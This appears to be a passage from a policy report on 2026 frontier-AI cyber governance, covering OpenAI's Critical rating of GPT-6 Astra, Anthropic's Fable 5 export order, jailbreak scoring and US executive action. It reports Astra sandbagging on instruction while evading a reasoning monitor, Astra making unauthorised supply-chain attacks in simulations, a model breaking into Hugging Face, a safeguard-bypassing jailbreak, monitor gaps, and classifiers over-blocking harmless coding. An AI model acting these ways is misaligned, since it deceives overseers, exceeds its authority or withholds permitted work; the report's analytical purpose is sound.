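OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in the same software, all made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text. It also found two zero-days that OpenAI had not planted and used them in its attacks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives Astra's score on this set as 39.0 percent. Contamination in the older test probably explains some of the drop from 100 percent, but the newer flaws may also be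 harder to exploit.

Neither version directly tests the first Critical condition, which concerns flaws that nobody has found. To test that, OpenAI's security experts had Astra look for such flaws in a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of the job.

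After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that their test copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours. This is strong evidence of what Astra can do to those two targets, but two is a small number for a condition that requires "many". OpenAI has not named the products, to protect users who may not have installed fixes, so outsiders cannot judge how well defended the products were.

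Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, got more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that used real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and a modern mobile device, among other targets, and Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and did not break into any fully hardened target. One of its browser attacks worked only because Irregular had switched off a layer of protection.

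Both Critical conditions concern hardened targets, so Irregular's findings alone would not have established whether Astra met them. OpenAI's experts did report success against hardened products, and their results could differ from Irregular's because the targets or the time allowed were different. On the evidence available in September, the rating looks like a reasonable decision in a close case. Someone who required proof from outside the company could have kept Astra at High.

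Stronger outside evidence became available on 1 December. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

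Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching for intruders and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Even with these limits, the test is closely relevant to the second Critical condition, an attack from start to finish on a well-defended target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber ability since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Astra had been on sale for three months when AISI published the result.

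Findings that a model falls below a threshold are harder to check than findings that it reaches one. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. This weakens OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, although Astra hid its underperformance only when instructed to. It does not cast doubt on the Critical cyber rating, because a model cannot fake a working attack.

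### Who may do what with Astra

The Critical rating measures what Astra can do without safeguards. OpenAI based its decision to release the model on whether the safeguards were good enough, so it sold Astra to the general public despite the rating, but gave different users different levels of access.

Ordinary users get a model trained to refuse harmful cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick OpenAI's models into helping, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also screen conversations about hacking and biological or chemical weapons. They pass suspicious ones to a second AI model, which can block the answer. Users without trusted access cannot use Astra for large-scale searches for software flaws or for attacks that chain several flaws together.

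A separate production monitor watches for harmful actions by Astra itself, such as moving sensitive data without permission. It reads the model's reasoning and actions while the model works and can pause or end the task. But one older programming interface has no monitoring of this kind, because it does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. On another, the monitor can send alerts but cannot connect separate requests or pause the work automatically.

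OpenAI applies a stricter version of Astra's training to accounts it considers higher risk. For these users, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would normally answer. OpenAI can also add monitoring, cut off advanced cyber or biology features, or suspend the account. Companies whose products run on Astra can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without blocking everyone else.

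Verified defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, a level of access within OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A small group of testers received Astra's advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to expand Daybreak Blue in phases. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals verify their identity and must turn on extra account security. OpenAI is also restricting access for high-risk organisations and countries.

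Defenders can do much more with Astra through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a sample attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of unrestricted cyber requests. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the programme allows more defensive work without removing the other limits.

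OpenAI did not apply these controls to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity and gave the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. This avoids restricting weaker models because of a stronger model in the same family, but either model would need a new assessment if it were later improved.

### The cost to legitimate users

OpenAI acknowledged before the release that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. The monitors may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review what happened and resume. For a business that uses Astra through the API, the task simply stops. Because OpenAI does not keep some customers' data, it cannot always explain an interruption to them in detail.

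The restrictions also slow people who repair software. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the restrictions will prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. The 2.4 percent completion rate shows how much a defender without credentials loses. An attacker with another capable model loses much less, so the value of the controls depends partly on what rival developers release.

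### Lowering or contesting a rating

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly lowered the rating of a released model. OpenAI's August and September announcements about Astra give no test for ending the Critical designation, no date for reviewing it, and no way for users, competitors or independent researchers to contest it. A user can ask for trusted access or resume a paused task, but those steps affect only that user. The same is true of Anthropic's list of covered models.

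Better evidence could change a precautionary rating. Anthropic said this about Opus 4, and OpenAI has said it about Astra's High rating in biology. OpenAI gave that rating because Astra passed three of four indicative thresholds, although two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI might reach a different conclusion after laboratory studies of how much the model helps people. It has made no similar statement about Astra's cyber rating.

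The cyber rating could also become outdated, because "hardened" describes the defences of other people's software, and those defences improve. If companies use models like Astra to repair their systems, a model that could break into many of them in 2026 might break into only a few in 2028. In biology, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices at the High level against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of better tools since then is no reason to lower that rating.

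OpenAI can loosen the controls without changing the rating. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's April 2025 statement that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

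OpenAI can also redefine the categories. The same April 2025 revision moved two kinds of autonomous behaviour, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, from the closely tracked categories to a list of research topics without High and Critical thresholds, because OpenAI judged that it did not yet understand those threats well enough. The rewrite it announced in August 2026 could change what a Critical rating requires, even if Astra and the evidence about it stay the same.

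### Should developers rate their own models?

The Astra case shows why self-designation is attractive. OpenAI made its finding public within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it restricted its own staff's use of the model weeks before release. By contrast, the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks just to notify the Commission. OpenAI also had evidence that would be hard for an outsider to get, including the model without its safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and details of flaws too dangerous to publish. A regulator that waited for a finished product would have missed the risk during training. OpenAI's other model was still being trained when it broke into Hugging Face during a test.

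That incident is also a reason not to rely on the developer, since OpenAI had full access to the model and still underestimated it. A developer with full access can still be tempted to assume that a valuable product is safe, and it can lose customers by delaying a frontier model. OpenAI's willingness to call Astra Critical counts in its favour, because a company that wanted to avoid restrictions could have called the evidence inconclusive. But the label also publicizes how powerful Astra is, and OpenAI still released the model two days later.

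The conflict of interest is therefore greatest when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but states no probability or margin of error. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that because the safeguards sections set no level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For Astra, the Safety Advisory Group and management relied on an internal safeguards report, but the public has only a summary of it. Some secrecy is justified because the full report could help attackers, but an independent body could read it in confidence.

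Outside testers did examine parts of the case. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's own criteria for a serious one. OpenAI had also called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits, partly because it never took the opportunity to misbehave in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. OpenAI had already released Astra by then, and it has not committed in its announcements to reopening the decision when outside evidence conflicts with it.

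## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also restrict a model after its developer has judged it safe to sell. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to them. It was the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order lasted 18 days. Commerce gave Anthropic no hearing beforehand, and the two sides settled the matter privately.

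### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find and fix flaws in important software.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

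More notice might not have helped much. Businesses build models into internal tools, automated agents and their own products, so a foreign employee can use a model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace all these connections, including any software that switches automatically to the newest model.

On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had remained offline, returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

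Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5, even without a formal order.

### The power to "inform" a company

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sends these letters to tell one company that it now needs a licence for transactions that did not need one before. BIS has mostly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are confidential and often come before a public rule.

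The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In the letter, Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It did not explain what those services might do with the models. The rest of the government's reasoning has to be inferred from later statements and the terms on which it lifted the order.

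The law gives a company in this position little protection. BIS doesn't have to warn it, consult the public or hear its side first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter or was required to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so on paper, cutting off all foreign users required less review than a licence to restore access for one of them.

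Challenging an order in court is also difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what Congress authorised. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Congress had not authorised the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

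The lawsuit raised the serious question of whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users see the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

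Commerce could reply in two ways. The first is that foreign developers can copy some of a model's skill by training their own models on its answers, so access may give away part of the technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests the second, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a regulated item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This argument could justify controls on certain answers, but it is a weaker basis for barring every foreigner from every use, and Commerce's letter did not mention individual answers.

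The order was easier to defend where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The military intelligence regulation was also an odd choice for a worldwide ban, because it concerns particular countries, while Commerce applied the order even to Canadians and Britons.

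### The dispute over the evidence

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Most of the government's public case came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the bypass as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Sacks also said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic refused because it thought the bypass was harmless.

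Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to routine defensive work but to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

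This is the most specific evidence that either side has published, but it comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. Anthropic also changed its account slightly. On 12 June it mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and on 30 June it also acknowledged the exploit code. Its tests covered only what the Amazon team had reported, and someone more determined might have got more out of Fable 5 with the same method.

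Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic, though few people had seen the findings. One security researcher who had seen them said the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated the severity of the findings as unresolved. It also noted that the UK AI Security Institute had taken only hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Both claims can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked only on a narrower range of requests.

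Kessler told the House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can have a gap that matters. Still, it is awkward for Commerce if its own testers thought highly of safeguards it had found too weak. The government could resolve this by publishing its assessment without the technical details, but it apparently has not.

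### Ability, safeguards or marginal risk?

Officials seem to have been more worried about who could use the model than about its ability. Commerce let Mythos 5 return first, to organisations it trusted, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. If ability alone had been the problem, Mythos 5 should have come back last. There is still some reason to think that the order responded to ability, because it covered both versions despite their very different safeguards.

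The safeguards explain more of what happened, since a bypass set off the dispute and a better classifier helped end it. But they don't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. Commerce may have restricted the whole family to be safe.

The order makes least sense as a response to marginal risk. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign attacker who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which both remained available. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Meanwhile, defenders lost a tool they were using to repair software.

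The best argument for the order is that nobody knew on 12 June how much the bypass could unlock. Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, and a method that unlocked a little of that skill might have unlocked much more. OpenAI later used similar reasoning when it could not rule out Critical ability in GPT-6 Astra. On this view, a short suspension while experts checked the method would be reasonable, even if the bypass turned out to be minor.

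But testers can find a jailbreak in almost any model, so the same argument could justify suspending all of them. Anthropic warned that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. A precautionary order needs a limit, and this one had no expiry date or stated test for ending it. A proposal published in War on the Rocks would supply both. The government would have to prove its case with an independently validated finding and a written decision, and an order would lapse if it missed its deadlines.

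### The terms of exit

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, users saw a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the settlement inconvenienced programmers while adding almost no safety.

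Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the relevant agencies about them and share its fixes for independent testing.
- It will show the government its reports on malicious users before it publishes them.
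- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It isn't clear which of these were conditions for lifting the order. Some extended work Anthropic was already doing, and Anthropic gave no deadlines or penalties for any of them. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests.

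The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticises the settlement because the two sides reached it through private letters, which set no public standard for when the government will act or what will satisfy it. The next developer can't tell whether it needs to block a reported technique 99 percent of the time, block it 90 percent of the time, or show that weaker models can do the same thing. The think tank also worries that companies will share less about their vulnerabilities if disclosure can lead to a recall. That danger seems real here, since the evidence came from a partner's safety research.

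Kessler, by contrast, said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Under that process, which is officially voluntary, developers can submit models for testing before release. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Commerce acted against Anthropic before the government could have set up the process.

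Export law allowed a more open approach. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category for newly restricted items. Every developer would then know the rule, and it would apply equally to Anthropic's rivals.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the missing standard with the four-factor test for jailbreaks that it proposed when the order ended. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company published a draft scoring system called Cyber Jailbreak Severity in early July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic wrote the draft with feedback from its Glasswing partners.

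Each factor has its own scoring rule:

- **Capability gain**, the help a jailbreak gives beyond existing tools, gets the top score for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** scores higher the less effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to put it to use.
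- **Discoverability** gets full marks if the technique is already public, and zero if a trusted researcher has kept it secret.

Evaluators add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

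If Anthropic's tests were right, weaker models could do the same work, so the jailbreak in the Amazon report added no capability and would score CJS-0 under the draft. If Sacks was right about the cyber weapon, the jailbreak would score much higher. The draft correctly focuses on capability gain, but it doesn't say who should assess it when the developer and the government disagree.

Capability gain can also understate danger because it depends on what other tools can do, and those tools keep improving. If several developers release equally dangerous models at about the same time, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what the others already offer, so each could get a low score while the total danger rises.

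CNAS proposes four similar criteria. Its main addition is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. More importantly, CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on models from across the industry. Those agencies, rather than Anthropic, would then have made the comparison with weaker models.

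Anthropic does not appear to have published a final version of its scale, and no government appears to have adopted it. The company opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also warn other developers about the same problem, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They are not paid, and the channel doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

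### The "supply chain risk" designation

When the export order arrived, Anthropic was already in court against the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The department had designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. Some observers suspected that the export order was part of the same feud, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating it. The administration's allies denied any connection. The evidence for one is circumstantial, and a different department issued the order, after a specific report, and withdrew it within three weeks.

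The earlier dispute was over contract terms. Anthropic let the military use Claude for many purposes, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth and President Trump announced that the government would stop using its products.

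The department relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code before Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco. She ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and gave her final judgment on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated the statute.

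The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military installed it. By August they had backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. They still claimed that they could not trust Anthropic, partly because it had criticised them in the press.

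Challenges under the second law, section 4713 of title 41, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with military technology during an armed conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

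The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate statutes, but the judges differed on how closely to examine a national security claim. Judge Lin asked whether the stated risk was the real reason. The majority in Washington gave the Secretary much more discretion over how to handle the risks of a new technology. A developer's chance of overturning a designation may therefore depend heavily on which law the government chooses.

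A better classifier helped to end the export order, but neither a better classifier nor any test of Claude could have ended this designation. The department had objected to Anthropic's terms and said that it did not trust the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

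## The US classified test and the bills in Congress

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under general export law, President Trump signed an order written specifically for advanced AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, created a category of "covered frontier models" and gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, the main role in deciding which models belong in it. The test for the category is classified. Members of Congress have since proposed public rules for frontier models, but none had become law by early December.

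### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the level at which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition.
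3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

This threshold is based on capability, but only in hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA should test a model with its safeguards on or off, a choice that could put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in different categories. The order also leaves unclear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both.

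Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and that the public may have to wait longer. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer that followed every step could wait much more than a month to sell its model.

Early access is meant to help defenders, because organisations that get a powerful model first can repair their systems before attackers have it. Another part of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

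The order gives developers no way to appeal if they disagree with the NSA. It also sets no review date and no procedure for removing a model from the category, and under a standard closing clause it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

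The label has no formal effect by itself, because the developer still chooses whether to hand over the model. Its practical effect depends on how officials treat a developer that refuses.

### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The framework explicitly does not restrict released open models, whose weights anyone can download.

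That leaves out some strong competitors. Many of the best open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more worried about a few companies dominating closed AI than about Chinese competition. Officials had separately considered trade restrictions on Chinese models and an advisory discouraging their use.

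The exemption has a practical justification, since nobody can withdraw published weights. But this also makes review before release more important for open models than for closed ones, and the framework apparently makes that review voluntary for developers.

The public has lost another source of evidence. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

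### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and gave the government their names. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

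On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted 12 days. Neither side published the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet or said whether the NSA had applied its new benchmark.

The order also does not cover this limit. Its 30 days apply to the government's access before trusted partners get the model, but OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 and everyone else was waiting. De Mooy notes that nobody outside the process knew when the countdown had started, what could extend it or what would happen when it ended. She adds that roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models that summer, with no published criteria for joining them.

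### Is this licensing in practice?

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system anyway, through steps that would not amount to one separately: the government sets a standard, decides who gets a model early and tells the developer when it may sell to the public. The export order against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused. The law firm HSF Kramer likewise concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the formally voluntary review.

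Before Commerce acted against Anthropic, a LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, had already called the order a de facto licensing requirement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that a developer can still legally say no. The order cites no statute that would let the government compel a review, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no statutory basis. OpenAI agreed to the limit on GPT-5.6, and nobody has shown that the government would have punished it for refusing.

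Still, the arrangement looks close to licensing for the largest US developers, which have a lot to lose from a dispute with the government. It is worse for them in one respect, because cooperating doesn't give them the protection that a licence would give to some degree. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials on the risks, and Commerce restricted the model anyway.

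The case for keeping the test secret is stronger than the administration's critics sometimes acknowledge. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. OpenAI had this problem when Astra recalled published flaws during a cyber test. Publishing the tasks might also reveal which attacks the NSA finds difficult, or which software flaws it knows about.

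These reasons justify hiding the questions, but not the threshold, the length of a review or its outcome. De Mooy points to encryption export rules, which for decades stated the controlled key lengths publicly while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability is harder to quantify than key length, but even a rough public description, like OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating, would help a developer predict whether the NSA might designate its model.

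The main argument for a voluntary system is that agencies can start without waiting for Congress and can change the test as models improve. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of government access, and Trump refused to sign it because he feared losing the US lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the cut to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The LessWrong post criticized the order but called the cut probably wise because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

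OpenAI did delay the public launch of GPT-5.6, which weakens Sacks's claim. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

A voluntary system can also miss the companies that most need checking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Just Security's concern is that the leading companies that do take part can help write rules that favour them over smaller rivals, because the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other group.

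### Three bills before Congress

Three proposals would write federal control of frontier models into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

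Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November and asked for comments. Maloy is its only Republican backer. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

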